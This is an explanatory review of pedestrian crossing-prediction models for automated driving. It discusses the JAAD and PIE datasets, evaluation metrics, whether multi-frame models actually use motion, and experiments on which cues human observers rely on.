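# What pedestrian-crossing predictors rely on, and whether seeing several frames makes them predictors of motion

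## What a crossing predictor is given and what it is asked

A pedestrian crossing predictor is a computer model that takes a short video of a person near the road and outputs the probability that the person will cross in front of the car carrying the camera. Engineers want such models for automated cars and driver-assistance systems so that a car can brake or change course before the person steps into the road. Most of the research uses a single camera behind the windscreen and data from the car's own sensors.

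Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2016), in *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)*, describe a typical encounter. A woman walks towards the kerb looking at her phone. Near the edge she looks up and slows down, because the car is still moving. The car slows, she speeds up, and she crosses. An automated car in that position has to decide whether to yield while she is hesitating. It may brake unnecessarily if she meant to wait, or hit her if it drives on and she steps out. Some of the clues to what she will do are changes over time, such as the slowing of her step. But a single photograph would already show a good deal, since she is at the kerb and facing the road.

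### Wanting to cross, crossing, and being in the way

*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) separates three tasks that papers on this subject often mix up. Intention estimation concerns crossing intention, the pedestrian's wish to cross, which no camera can record. Action prediction concerns crossing action, the observable event of the pedestrian crossing in front of the ego-vehicle (the car that carries the camera). Event risk assessment concerns where the pedestrian will end up relative to that car. For this task, Rasouli and Kotseruba divide the image into twelve vertical strips, group the strips into six risk classes by distance from the centre, and have the model predict which class the pedestrian will be in three seconds later.

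The questions of whether a pedestrian intends to cross and whether they will cross can have opposite answers. Someone waiting for a gap in traffic may intend to reach a shop across the street, but the car may have passed before they cross. Intending to cross but not crossing is the most common case in PIE, one of the two datasets on which researchers train and score most crossing predictors. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* lists 1,842 pedestrians, of whom 519 intend to cross and do, 894 intend to and do not, and 429 do not intend to. The correct answer is "yes" for 77% of them on intention and 28% on action. A model that estimated every intention correctly and gave the same answers for action would be wrong about action for almost half of these people.

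Paper titles are a poor guide to which task is meant. Rasouli and Kotseruba found that the literature uses "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally often, and that both terms nearly always refer to the action. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes*, report similar confusion, which extends to trajectory prediction, the forecasting of a person's future positions. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) reserves "intention" for the internal decision. Landry and Akhloufi (2026), in *TrajFusionNet+*, use "crossing intention" for a model they train and score on whether the person crosses.

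### From video to a yes or no

In a working car, a network called a detector first draws a rectangle, the bounding box, around each person in each frame separately. A tracker then links the boxes across frames into a history of each person. *Forecasting Pedestrian Trajectory with Machine-Annotated Training Data* (2019) used two off-the-shelf detectors and a tracker called DeepSORT, and discarded boxes less than 50 pixels high and tracks shorter than 25 frames. *PCICF* (2025) also runs a detector, YOLO, before tracking and filtering.

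Research on crossing prediction mostly skips this stage. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) set out the protocol that most later papers follow. That protocol takes the boxes from the datasets' annotations, so published scores don't reflect the missed people and jittery boxes that a car on the road would have to handle.

The model receives the box as four numbers per frame, the image coordinates of two opposite corners. One box gives the person's position and, through its height, a rough estimate of distance. A sequence of boxes also gives displacement, but this combines the pedestrian's movement with the camera's. For example, a person standing still on the pavement drifts towards the edge of the picture as the car approaches. Pose is the estimated position of the person's joints. The benchmark uses the program OpenPose to locate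 18 joints, giving 36 numbers per frame.

The image inputs include local context, a patch that shows the pedestrian and the immediate surroundings. In the benchmark, this patch is one and a half times the size of the pedestrian's bounding box. Kotseruba and colleagues also tried only the area inside the box, the surroundings with the person greyed out, and the whole scene. Some models receive optical flow, a precomputed map of how far each point in the picture has shifted between two frames. The last common input is the ego-vehicle's speed. It does not describe the pedestrian directly, but in recorded driving it may reflect the human driver's judgement, since a driver who expects someone to cross will often have begun to brake.

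Kotseruba and colleagues, for example, proposed a model called PCPA alongside their benchmark. For each prediction, it receives 64 numbers for the boxes, 576 for the pose, 16 for the speed, and 16 colour patches that together hold about 2.4 million pixel values.

The sixteen frames, called the observation window, cover 0.53 seconds at 30 frames per second. Before the benchmark, papers had used anything from a single frame to 300. Many had sampled from a pedestrian's whole track, including frames in which the person was already crossing, which makes prediction easy and raises the average score. The protocol excludes such frames by requiring the last observed frame to fall between one and two seconds before the person starts to cross, an interval called the time to event. Kotseruba and colleagues chose this range because events on the street are too unpredictable to forecast much further ahead,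 and because it leaves time for an emergency manoeuvre by a car, which travels about 14 metres per second at 50 km/h. On PIE, accuracy fell by up to 20% as the time to event grew from one second to two.

A person who never crosses has no such moment, so the protocol uses the last frame in which they are visible. *NightSteps* (2026), a dataset filmed at night, similarly uses a frame in which the non-crosser is clearly visible. For these people, the time remaining is measured to an arbitrary moment, so crossers and non-crossers may differ in their typical size and position in the image for reasons unrelated to their decision whether to cross.

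Each pedestrian also yields several samples, because the windows overlap by 60% in PIE and 80% in JAAD, the other main dataset. With 80% overlap, each window in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) starts three frames, or a tenth of a second, after the previous one. Landry and Akhloufi train on 4,770 sequences from PIE, but these come from only 880 pedestrian tracks in the benchmark's training split.

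The set-up has hardly changed since 2021. *ESIA* (2026) defines it formally, with a label *y* that is 1 for crossing and 0 for not crossing. The model takes about half a second of frames, boxes and image patches and outputs a probability of crossing for each pedestrian. A cut-off, usually 0.5, turns the probability into a yes or a no.

Between input and output, the model has to combine the frames, and the main families do so differently:

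- A convolutional network of the three-dimensional kind slides small filters across height, width and time together, so that one filter can respond to a pattern spanning neighbouring frames.
- A recurrent network processes the frames one after another and updates a running summary at each step.
- A graph network treats joints or road users as points joined by links, and passes information along the links, in some designs from one frame to the next.
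- A transformer computes how much weight each frame should give to every other frame, and blends them accordingly.

Many models are hybrids. PCPA uses convolution for the image patches and recurrent networks for everything else. Landry and Akhloufi's model receives boxes and speeds for the whole window but images from only four moments in it, because further images added little accuracy and a lot of computing time. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) reviews a newer line of work that uses general models, which handle both pictures and text, to predict crossing. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) tested such models on JAAD and PIE with prompts that combine frames with information about the car's motion.

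### JAAD and PIE

The older dataset is York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset*, which consists of 346 clips, each five to ten seconds long, cut from more than 240 hours of driving. Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos count 60 clips from North America and 286 from Europe in *Are They Going to Cross?* (2017), and *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists the locations as North York, New York, Hamburg, Lviv and Kremenchuk. Most of the footage is from daytime, in weather from clear sky to heavy snow. The benchmark drops clips with night scenes, bad weather or low resolution, which leaves 323.

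JAAD contains 2,786 pedestrians, but only 686 have behaviour labels, and of these 495 cross and 191 do not. The other 2,100 are bystanders. Researchers therefore score models on two versions of the dataset with opposite class balances. In the version with behaviour labels only, 72% of the people cross, compared with 18% in the full version. The bystanders are also easy to tell apart from the labelled group. They are on average 20 to 45 metres from the car, compared with 6 to 20 metres for the labelled group, which clusters in the middle of the picture while the bystanders appear towards the sides. When Kotseruba and colleagues added the bystanders, the test became easier on average and scores rose by 10 to 20%. But the extra people did not help with the cases near the kerb, and the share of crossing samples that all three comparison models got wrong rose from 3% to 10%.

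JAAD has no speed measurements, only descriptions of the driver's actions, which Landry and Akhloufi convert into a scale from 0 (stopped) to 4 (accelerating). Its intention labels are also weak, because the annotators gave "no intention" to every bystander and "intention" to everyone else. Rasouli and Kotseruba declined to use the labels for that reason.

PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) followed in 2019 and fills several of these gaps. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues filmed over six hours of continuous driving in downtown Toronto, by day and in sunny or overcast weather, and recorded the car's speed from its diagnostic port. The action label states whether the person crossed in front of the car. Recording pedestrians' true intentions would have meant stopping them in the street and interviewing them, so Rasouli and colleagues instead showed human viewers a clip of about three seconds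 for each pedestrian and asked whether the person wanted to cross, with five answers ranging from a definite yes to a definite no. Five people in a laboratory and ten online workers judged every clip, and their average answer became the intention label.

The viewers' averaged ratings were highly consistent, with an intraclass correlation (1 means complete agreement) of 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online. This agreement doesn't show that the viewers were right, although there were only two cases where someone crossed and the viewers had not thought they intended to.

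The share of samples in PIE that end in a crossing varies with the traffic situation. Rasouli and Kotseruba count the crossing and non-crossing samples in its test set under various conditions, using a time to event of one to three seconds. When the ego-vehicle stands still during the observation window, 79% of the samples end in a crossing, compared with fewer than 4% when it travels at more than 30 km/h. The share is 68% when the car faces a red light and 15% when the light is green or yellow. It is 51% for people walking and 18% for people standing.

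### What the scores measure

These counts allow a worked example of the usual metrics, using a crude rule that predicts a crossing if the car is standing still and no crossing if it is moving. The rule uses no information about the pedestrian. Its scores can be calculated from Rasouli and Kotseruba's figures, but nobody has proposed it as a predictor.

| | Person crosses | Person does not cross |
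|---|---|---|
| Rule predicts crossing (car stationary) | 792 | 210 |
| Rule predicts no crossing (car moving) | 463 | 2,993 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, here 3,785 of 4,458, or 85%. Precision is the share of predicted crossings that happen, here 792 of 1,002, or 79%. Recall is the share of actual crossings that the rule predicts, here 792 of 1,255, or 63%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.70 here, and it drops sharply if either precision or recall is low.

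AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a fixed cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen crosser gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The stationary-car rule has an AUC of 0.78.

Accuracy is misleading because most people in the data do not cross. Answering "no" every time would be right for 72% of these samples but would miss every person who steps into the road. On the corresponding JAAD test set, the same answer would be right for 82%. Trained models can also favor "no". In Landry and Akhloufi's comparison of published results on the full JAAD dataset, PedFormer has the highest accuracy, 0.93, but a recall of 0.46, so it misses more than half of the crossings. Recall alone is also misleading. When Landry and Akhloufi retrained a recurrent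 model from 2022 on both datasets together, it had a recall of 1.00 on JAAD but an accuracy of 0.20, which is what a model gets by predicting that everyone will cross.

The stationary-car rule does well against real models. On the same PIE samples, SFGRU, a recurrent model that receives image patches, pose, boxes and speed, has an accuracy of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.65, both lower than the rule's. SFGRU ranks pedestrians better than the rule, with an AUC of 0.87, and PedFormer, the strongest of the four models that Rasouli and Kotseruba tested, beats the rule on every measure. But because a rule that ignores the pedestrian can get a respectable score, we can't tell from a model's score alone what its predictions depend on.

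Some papers offer examples instead. *MTF-Net* (2026) presents clips in which the predicted probability rises as the person's posture or head orientation changes or a first step begins, and treats this as showing that the model relies on more than momentary appearance. But a turned head is visible in a single frame, so a model that scored each frame separately would produce much the same rise as the person turned towards the road. The number of frames supplied is also weak evidence that a model uses motion. An early model for JAAD, as Kotseruba and colleagues describe it, extracts features from each frame and averages the predictions, so the order of the frames does not affect the result.

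A crossing predictor receives about sixteen frames of a person near the road. Does its prediction depend on how the person moves between frames, or would it be the same given only where the person stands, which way they face and how fast the car is going?

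## What it would take for several frames to yield a predictor of motion

Three models could give the same probability of crossing for a man who walks towards the kerb and slows down during the observation window, even though they use different information. One might use only the last frame, in which he is close to the road with one foot forward. Another might use all sixteen frames but not their order, like the early JAAD model that averages its predictions over the frames. A third might compare each frame with earlier ones and change its output because his steps are getting shorter.

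### Last frame, pooled frames and ordered change

The models differ in the kind of cue they can use. A static cue is available in a single frame, such as where the person stands or which way they face. A motion cue lies in the change between frames taken in order, such as speed or a slowing gait. A motion predictor is a model whose output depends on motion cues, and not only on static cues gathered from several frames. In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish static from dynamic information, and note that dynamic information is broader than motion, since a stationary flashing light changes without moving. A pedestrian signal that turns green halfway through the window is also dynamic information, but it is unrelated to how anyone walks.

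Pooling frames without regard to order can improve predictions for reasons unrelated to movement. A passing cyclist may hide the person's legs in the last frame but not in an earlier one, or the person may have glanced at the car early on and then looked away. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) calls this treatment of video a "bag of frames", which is a common name for it.

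A model that pools frames by averaging their separate scores retains nothing about movement, but one that compares positions across the window could estimate speed from how widely they spread, without knowing their order. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) found that general video-language models, which answer written questions about clips, need several frames for questions about speed but hardly need them in order. Direction and acceleration are harder to estimate without the order, because someone slowing to a halt at the kerb passes through the same positions as someone who sets off from the kerb in the opposite direction and speeds up. A model can tell the two apart only from the order of the frames or from the way the person faces, which is a static cue.

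### How much the earlier frames are worth

Information theory has a measure for what the earlier frames add to the last one, called conditional mutual information. For a window of sixteen frames it is

I(Y; X₁, …, X₁₅ | X₁₆) = H(Y | X₁₆) − H(Y | X₁, …, X₁₆)

Y is whether the person crosses, X₁ to X₁₆ are the frames in order, and H is the remaining uncertainty about Y, in bits, given the quantities after the bar. The formula measures how much the first fifteen frames reduce uncertainty about the outcome for someone who has already seen the sixteenth. For a window of T frames, T replaces 16 and T − 1 replaces 15.

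Suppose that 100 people look alike in the last frame and that 50 of them cross. With only that frame, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether each person will cross, and the best possible predictor is right half the time. Now suppose the earlier frames show that 50 of the 100 had been slowing down, and that 10 of these cross, compared with 40 of the others. Using the earlier frames as well reduces the uncertainty by 0.28 bits, to 0.72, and raises the best possible accuracy to 80%.

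*Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Gadgil, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves that, for an ideal classifier, the measure equals the average drop in cross-entropy loss when the classifier receives the extra input. Cross-entropy is the penalty classifiers are usually trained to minimize, and it is highest for confident wrong answers. *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (Beraha, Metelli and colleagues, 2019) shows that the measure also limits how much worse an ideal predictor can get when it loses an input.

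Beraha and colleagues describe two situations in which the value is zero. In the first, the remaining inputs already determine the outcome, as when the last frame shows someone stepping off the kerb. In the second, they determine the missing inputs. A posture in full stride comes close to this, because it implies the steps before it. So a person's movement can matter a great deal to whether they cross, even if the earlier frames add little to a prediction.

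A positive value doesn't show that motion matters either, because the formula also includes information about the legs that only the tenth frame shows. We can separate the information that the sixteen frames provide as an unordered set from what their order adds. Even with perfect training, a pooling model can't obtain what the order adds.

All of this describes the data, not what a trained crossing predictor uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. One standard method of measuring importance, which follows correlations in the data, still gave body mass index some weight because it varies with the inputs the model received. Another method, which breaks those correlations by intervening on the inputs, gave it none. The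 earlier frames of a crossing video could likewise be informative about the outcome but have no effect on the model's answer.

A model may also depend on earlier frames that would add nothing for an ideal predictor. Beraha and colleagues give the example of two inputs, Z and e^Z, and a target that is a weighted sum of both. Either input determines the other, so an ideal predictor needs only one, but a model restricted to straight-line relationships needs both. Similarly, a network that is poor at recognising a stride in one picture may benefit from a second picture that a better network would not need. For this reason, *Conditional probing* (2021) measures the information that a given family of models can use. It compares a model given the baseline input and a blank with one given the baseline and the new input.

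### Movement seen from a moving car

Ordered change in the image can come from the camera's movement as well as the pedestrian's. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side. The person's distance in pixels from the centre of the image is the focal length times the sideways distance, divided by the distance ahead: 1,000 × 4 / 20 = 200. The car either drives straight at 10 m/s (36 km/h) or stands still, and the person either walks towards the car's path at 1.4 m/s or stands still. Half a second later, the positions are as follows.

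| Car | Pedestrian | Distance ahead | Distance to the side | Pixels from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Standing | 15 m | 4.0 m | 267 |
| Moving | Walking | 15 m | 3.3 m | 220 |
| Stopped | Standing | 20 m | 4.0 m | 200 |
| Stopped | Walking | 20 m | 3.3 m | 165 |

From the moving car, the walker appears to drift 20 pixels outwards from the centre, even while approaching the car's path. A person standing still would drift 67 pixels, so the smaller drift is evidence of walking. But a person standing still would also drift 20 pixels if the car were travelling at about 3.6 m/s. A person walking at 2 m/s would not shift sideways in the picture at all, and would reach the car's path at the same moment as the car.

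A model that receives only the sideways positions therefore cannot tell these cases apart. The ego-vehicle's speed has a legitimate use in interpreting those positions, though it may also hint at the human driver's judgement.

Bounding boxes contain part of the missing information, because they grow as the car gets closer. A person 1.7 metres tall is 85 pixels high at 20 metres and 113 pixels high at 15. *GTransPDM* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives its crossing predictor the growth in box area from frame to frame as a substitute for measured distance, along with the car's speed and acceleration. *Context Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction using Factored Latent-Dynamic Conditional Random Fields* (Neogi, Hoy and colleagues, 2019) uses vertical shifts in the image instead. These reflect only the changing distance ahead, so the method can use them to estimate how much of the sideways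 shift that change causes and remove it. Both methods need accurate boxes. In the example, the box grows by only 1.4 pixels between the first two frames, so an error of a pixel or two in a detector's boxes would hide the growth until several frames had passed.

Turning causes a larger problem. With this camera, a two-degree turn shifts the pedestrian by about 35 pixels in the image, as far as walking would in half a second if the car were stopped. A speed reading doesn't measure turning. *Pedestrian Environment Model for Automated Driving* (2023) corrects boxes and joints for turning with data from the car's localisation system. Models for related tasks also take the vehicle's motion as input. *VM-MODNet* (2021) encodes this motion for every pixel to help separate moving objects from the static background, and *TrajMamba* (2026) combines it with past boxes to forecast where a pedestrian's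 box will go.

### What one frame already shows

People see movement in a photograph of someone in mid-stride. Vision scientists call this implied motion, and *Interactions between motion and form processing in the human visual system* traces it in art to poses that nobody could hold for long. Computers can also infer motion from a still image. The network in *Im2Flow* (2017) estimates optical flow from a single image, and *Deja Vu* (2018) learns from videos which movements go with which parts of a picture. A crossing predictor that uses only the last frame could therefore give higher probabilities to people walking towards the road, so its output would vary with their movement without depending on any motion cue.

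In *Pedestrian Path, Pose and Intention Prediction through Gaussian Process Dynamical Models*, Quintero, Parra and colleagues (2020) classified 302,470 motion-capture postures from 31 people as standing, starting to walk, walking or stopping. Their method was right 91.3% of the time when it used only the positions of 11 joints. Accuracy rose to 95.1% when they added how far each joint had moved since the previous posture, recorded 1/120 of a second earlier.

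That is a small gain overall, but two-thirds of the postures come from steady walking. For people starting to walk, the share the method recognised rose from 39% to 61%. With posture alone, the method also confused standing with walking, because a walker's legs come together in the middle of each step. The 39% may even overstate what single frames can achieve, since the method also used its own estimate of the previous activity.

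A model can score well at predicting what a person will do next just by recognising what they are doing now. Neogi and colleagues distinguish four cases: people who keep walking and cross, people who walk up and stop at the kerb, people who stand and stay there, and people who stand and then start to cross. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 keep walking, 45 stay standing, 5 stop and 5 start. If a model predicts that everyone walking will cross and everyone standing will stay, it will be right about 90 of them and wrong about the five who stop and the five who start.

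Neogi and colleagues tested models on 120 JAAD sequences that contain many more such changes. Of the 65 people who were walking at first, 45 crossed and 20 stopped. Of the 55 who were standing, 40 started to cross and 15 stayed. Assuming that everyone would keep walking or standing as they were would be right for 69% of the walkers and 27% of those standing. A recurrent network that received only the pedestrian's motion averaged 76% and 34% over the two seconds before the event, and 88% and 66% in the second after it. Before the event, then, even a network given only motion did little better than that assumption. A different type of model proposed in the same paper did better on the standing group, with 46%.

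The time to event also matters. When Xie and colleagues moved the end of the window to the moment of crossing, accuracy on PIE rose to 99%, because the task had become recognising a crossing under way. Movement can also be misleading. *PedFormer* (2022) shows a person walking towards the road to board a streetcar. Every model in the comparison classified this person as crossing.

### Altering the frames

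Researchers can test how a trained model uses its frames by altering them and seeing how the output changes. The expected result for each use follows from its definition.

| Test | Model using the last frame | Model pooling frames | Model using ordered change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last frame only | No change | Loses static cues visible only in earlier frames | Loses all motion cues |
| Last frame repeated sixteen times | No change | Same as last frame only | Responds as if nothing had moved |
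| Earlier frames shuffled, last frame kept in place | No change | No change | Less accurate where movement matters |
| All frames reversed | Responds to the oldest frame | No change | Responds as if an approach were a retreat |
| Playback at double speed, same last frame | No change | Little change | Responds as if the person were walking twice as fast |

To double the playback speed, a researcher takes every second frame from about one second of video. The car's speed reading must also double, or the car will appear to cover more ground than its speed allows. In every test, the researcher must keep the boxes, pose, image patches and speed matched, and recompute any optical flow. Otherwise, a model could recover the original frame order from an unchanged input.

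Reordering frames to test a transformer needs particular care, since the model usually receives a position number with each frame. If the frames change places but keep their old numbers, the model may still recover the original order. *Causality Matters* (2025) reverses the frames and the numbers separately in general video models to see which matters. Rahman used the same approach and found two models with similar scores that gave opposite answers when the frames and numbers were in different orders.

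Some of these tests give a crossing predictor impossible input. If a frame is repeated for half a second while the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the pedestrian would have to be moving away at 10 m/s to stay the same size. The result is easier to interpret when the car is stationary. Reversing footage from a moving car causes a similar problem, because the pedestrian's box shrinks as if the car were backing up while the speed reading still shows it driving forwards.

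If accuracy drops when the frames are reversed, the model may have followed the reversed movement, or the strange input may have confused it. Rahman distinguishes the two by also scoring answers against the label that would be correct for the reversed clip. This works for questions such as whether an object moved left or right, but not for crossing, because reversing a video of a person who crossed doesn't produce a video of a person who decided to wait. The best available check is whether the predicted probability of crossing changes in the expected direction, for instance falling when reversal turns an approach to the kerb into a retreat.

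Shuffled frames may also lower a model's accuracy because they are unfamiliar. *Are you Struggling?* (2024), which concerns people assembling objects, therefore tested models on shuffled frames both with and without retraining them on such frames. Retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy but not all of it. *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Understanding for Video Question Answering via Decoupling Spatial-Temporal Modeling* (2022) rightly objects that retraining only shows how well the task can be solved without frame order. Testing the model without retraining gives evidence about what information it uses, although unfamiliarity may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

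An unchanged score after shuffling is also weak evidence that frame order has no effect. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) notes that an average can stay the same while individual answers change in opposite directions, so researchers should compare the probabilities for each pedestrian. The result also depends on the clips. *VidConv* (2022) finds that the same kinds of video model are more sensitive to frame order on one dataset than on another. If a person stands still in front of a stopped car, the sixteen frames are almost identical, and shuffling them will barely affect even a model that relies on motion. The most informative clips show people who stop at the kerb or start from it, because predicting from their present state alone gives the wrong answer.

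## Experiments on what human observers use

People can often tell from a few seconds of video whether a pedestrian is about to cross. Psychologists have studied what these judgements depend on by hiding or altering part of the picture and counting viewers' errors, much as engineers do with trained models. Other researchers have measured pedestrians directly to find out which movements come before a crossing.

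### Hiding the head, the feet or the whole body

Schmidt and Färber (2009), in *Pedestrians at the kerb*, showed people videos of ordinary traffic and asked whether a pedestrian would cross in the next moment. One version of the videos was complete, and the other four hid the traffic, the feet, the heads, or everything about the pedestrian except their position (University of the Bundeswehr Munich, *Assistance Systems to Recognize the Behavioral Intention of other Road Users*). Only the last version, which left just the pedestrian's trajectory, led to more errors.

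Viewers learned less from a pedestrian's changing position than from the movement of the body. The head, feet and traffic may still be useful cues, since viewers who couldn't see one of them could still see everything else. A person about to step out may lean forward, turn their shoulders and lift a foot at almost the same time, in which case a viewer who can't see the foot loses little information.

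The experiment also doesn't separate static cues from motion cues, because hiding the body removed both the direction the person was facing and the swing of the legs. Schmidt and Färber would have needed a version with still pictures to tell which of the two their viewers had relied on.

*Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed* (Theisen, Bergen and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier study in which Schmidt and others asked viewers which cues they had used. Head movements made up 28% of the viewers' comments, walking 24%, and leg and foot movements 10%, while only 16% concerned the traffic. Yet hiding the heads did not significantly increase errors in the 2009 experiment. Viewers may have switched to other cues when they could not see the heads, or they may have been wrong about what they had been using.

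People are sometimes wrong about what they rely on when deciding to cross. According to *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), most people say they make eye contact with the driver before they cross. A survey and two experiments in that paper indicate that they mostly do not see the driver at all and respond to how the car is moving.

### The path of the body and the way it moves

A laboratory experiment on a different task separates movement from the surroundings more clearly. Stapel, Hunnius and Bekkering (2012), in *Online prediction of others’ actions*, filmed actors who walked a few steps and then crawled, either under a table or beside it. A ball lay either on the floor, as something to crawl towards, or on the table, where it was irrelevant. The video paused halfway through the second step, and viewers predicted whether the actor would start crawling or take another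 step, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

Stapel and colleagues then edited the same videos, moving the ball from the floor to the table or vice versa for a second group of viewers, and covering it with a black panel for a third. The results below are grouped by what the actor was doing during filming, regardless of how the video was edited.

| Filmed action | Ball in its original place (18 viewers) | Ball moved (27 viewers) | Ball hidden (23 viewers) |
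|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling under the table to the ball | 73% | 70% | 74% |
| Crawling under the table, no ball on the floor | 55% | 57% | 54% |
| Crawling beside the table to the ball | 57% | 55% | 56% |
| Crawling beside the table, no ball on the floor | 56% | 59% | 61% |

Viewers did best when the actor had been heading under the table for the ball, even if the video showed them the ball somewhere else or not at all. Adding a ball to the other under-table videos barely helped. The actors evidently moved differently when they had a target in a tight space, and viewers picked this up. Stapel and colleagues conclude that kinematics, or how the body moves, play a crucial role in prediction. They suggest the actors may have slowed down more before the table, but they did not test which feature of the movement mattered.

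This finding is compatible with Schmidt and Färber's result, even though a trajectory is also movement, if people rely on how the body moves and the path alone conveys too little of it. A trajectory describes the path of the whole person, while much of what Stapel and colleagues call kinematics happens within the body, in the length of a step or the bend of the back. Viewers who see only a moving position miss nearly all of that.

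These results are also compatible with people relying on posture. Stapel and colleagues did not test still pictures either, and an actor about to crawl may already be bending down when the video pauses. Their viewers also knew from the start that the actor would crawl and only had to judge when. Someone watching a pedestrian does not know whether the person will cross, so the surroundings may matter more on the street than in the laboratory.

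The comparison is relevant to crossing predictors that receive only bounding boxes, because their input is roughly the information Schmidt and Färber's viewers had in the trajectory condition, plus the changing size of the box.

### Head turns and walking speed

Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), in *Agreeing to Cross*, found that pedestrians at crosswalks without signals looked at the approaching cars before crossing in more than 90% of cases. Looking is still a poor predictor of crossing if people who decide to wait look just as often.

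Theisen and colleagues examined how looking changes over time. In their experiment, 36 people wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a city and walked on a treadmill that allows walking in any direction. Each person walked down an alley to a series of two-lane roads. On most roads, one car approached from the left or right at a constant 30, 40 or 50 km/h, and the walker could cross in front of it or wait. The car started when the walker was 5.5 metres from the kerb, where the road came into view. The main analysis covers 32 people and 1,152 encounters.

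Theisen and colleagues calculated how well two measurements separated the crossings from the waits: average walking speed, and how fast the head was turning in either direction. No human observers guessed whether these pedestrians would cross. The scores are AUC values averaged over the participants, so 0.5 is chance.

| Time since the road came into view | Head turning | Walking speed |
|---|---|---|
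| First second | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| First three seconds together | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Between five and six seconds, around the time of stepping off the kerb | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Head turning was the better predictor early on because, after seeing the car, people who were going to cross were quick to look the other way to check the second lane, while those who were going to wait mostly kept their eyes on the car. Walking speed became the better predictor three to four seconds after the road came into view, because by then the people who were going to wait were slowing down.

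A single frame would miss much of the early difference. When a pedestrian is looking away from the car, only earlier frames can show whether they have already seen it, judged the gap and decided to go, or have not noticed it yet. Sixteen frames, about half a second of video, might not be enough either. Among people who crossed and whose first look was towards the car, head turning peaked at an average of 80 to 100 degrees per second. At that rate, the head turns 40 to 50 degrees in half a second, which is less than a full look from one side of the road to the other.

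People stepped off the kerb about 5.5 seconds after the road came into view. The usual observation window for crossing predictors ends one to two seconds before the crossing, which here would be 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the road came into view. By then, walking speed was already a better predictor than head turning. If pedestrians on the street behave in the same way, head turning would be most useful to a model that predicts further ahead than current ones do.

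The timing may differ on the street. The treadmill carries people back to its centre when they stop, so stopping took about twice as long as in real traffic. People who can stop faster may begin to slow down later, and head turning would then keep its lead for longer. The participants also walked more slowly than pedestrians usually do, and the cars never reacted to them. Head turning kept its early lead when Theisen and colleagues varied how heavily they smoothed the data, but in some versions the difference was not statistically significant.

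Posture may also change too late to help in the usual test. In a motion-tracking experiment that Theisen and colleagues cite, people who started from a standstill moved their head and shoulders forward 0.8 seconds before the ankle moved, their hips 0.6 seconds before and their knees 0.3 seconds before. An observation window that ends at least one second before the first step would include none of these movements. For a person waiting at the kerb, a predictor would have to rely on earlier signs, such as glances at the traffic, or on the situation.

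### Expecting people to carry on

Like models, human viewers have trouble with pedestrians who stop or start walking. In *Exploring Collective Theory of Mind on Pedestrian Behavioral Intentions*, Elahi, Li and Tian (2024) cut off 24 dashcam videos one, three or five seconds before a chosen moment. In half of the videos, the pedestrian switched between walking and standing at that moment, and in the other half they carried on as before. A total of 120 online workers predicted what the pedestrian would be doing next.

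When the question was neutral, the workers answered 76% of the time that the person would carry on. With the ten answers to each clip combined, they identified 5 of the 34 changes. A second group answered a question that mentioned the change, such as whether a standing person would start walking, and identified 27. The share of clips judged correctly rose from 53% to 67%, and to 79% for clips that ended one second before the chosen moment.

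These percentages make the second group look more perceptive than it was. Elahi and colleagues counted a clip as correct if at least five of the ten answers were right, and ten coin tosses would pass 62% of the time. Individual answers were right only 52% of the time for the reworded question and 51% for the neutral one. The workers passed on 19 of the 24 one-second clips, and coin tosses would pass on about 15. The experiment shows that wording strongly affects which answer people give, but it provides little evidence that they could predict the changes.

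The expectation that people will carry on may also partly explain a result that seems to show foresight. *When Do They Cross?* (2025) uses videos from *PSI*, a dataset in which viewers estimate a pedestrian's crossing intention from the driver's perspective as the situation develops. For each frame, the researchers averaged the judgements of 24 raters, counting "crossing" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "not crossing" as 0. They treated an average above 0.67 as a clear expectation of crossing and one below 0.33 as a clear expectation of not crossing. In 111 cases, they measured the time between the raters' expectation becoming clear and the pedestrian's action.

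On average, the raters reached a clear judgement 1.01 seconds before the action for pedestrians who walked up and crossed (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.95 seconds) and 0.98 seconds before it for those who sped up and crossed (0.22 to 1.75). For the other three groups, which include people who slowed down and did not cross, the judgement came after the action on average, but the confidence intervals included zero lag. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant overall.

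Both groups in which the raters were ahead were people who were already walking and went on to cross. Raters who assumed that every walker would keep going would have been early in exactly these cases. The researchers would need to count how often the raters were equally confident about walkers who then stopped to show that the raters had noticed something more.

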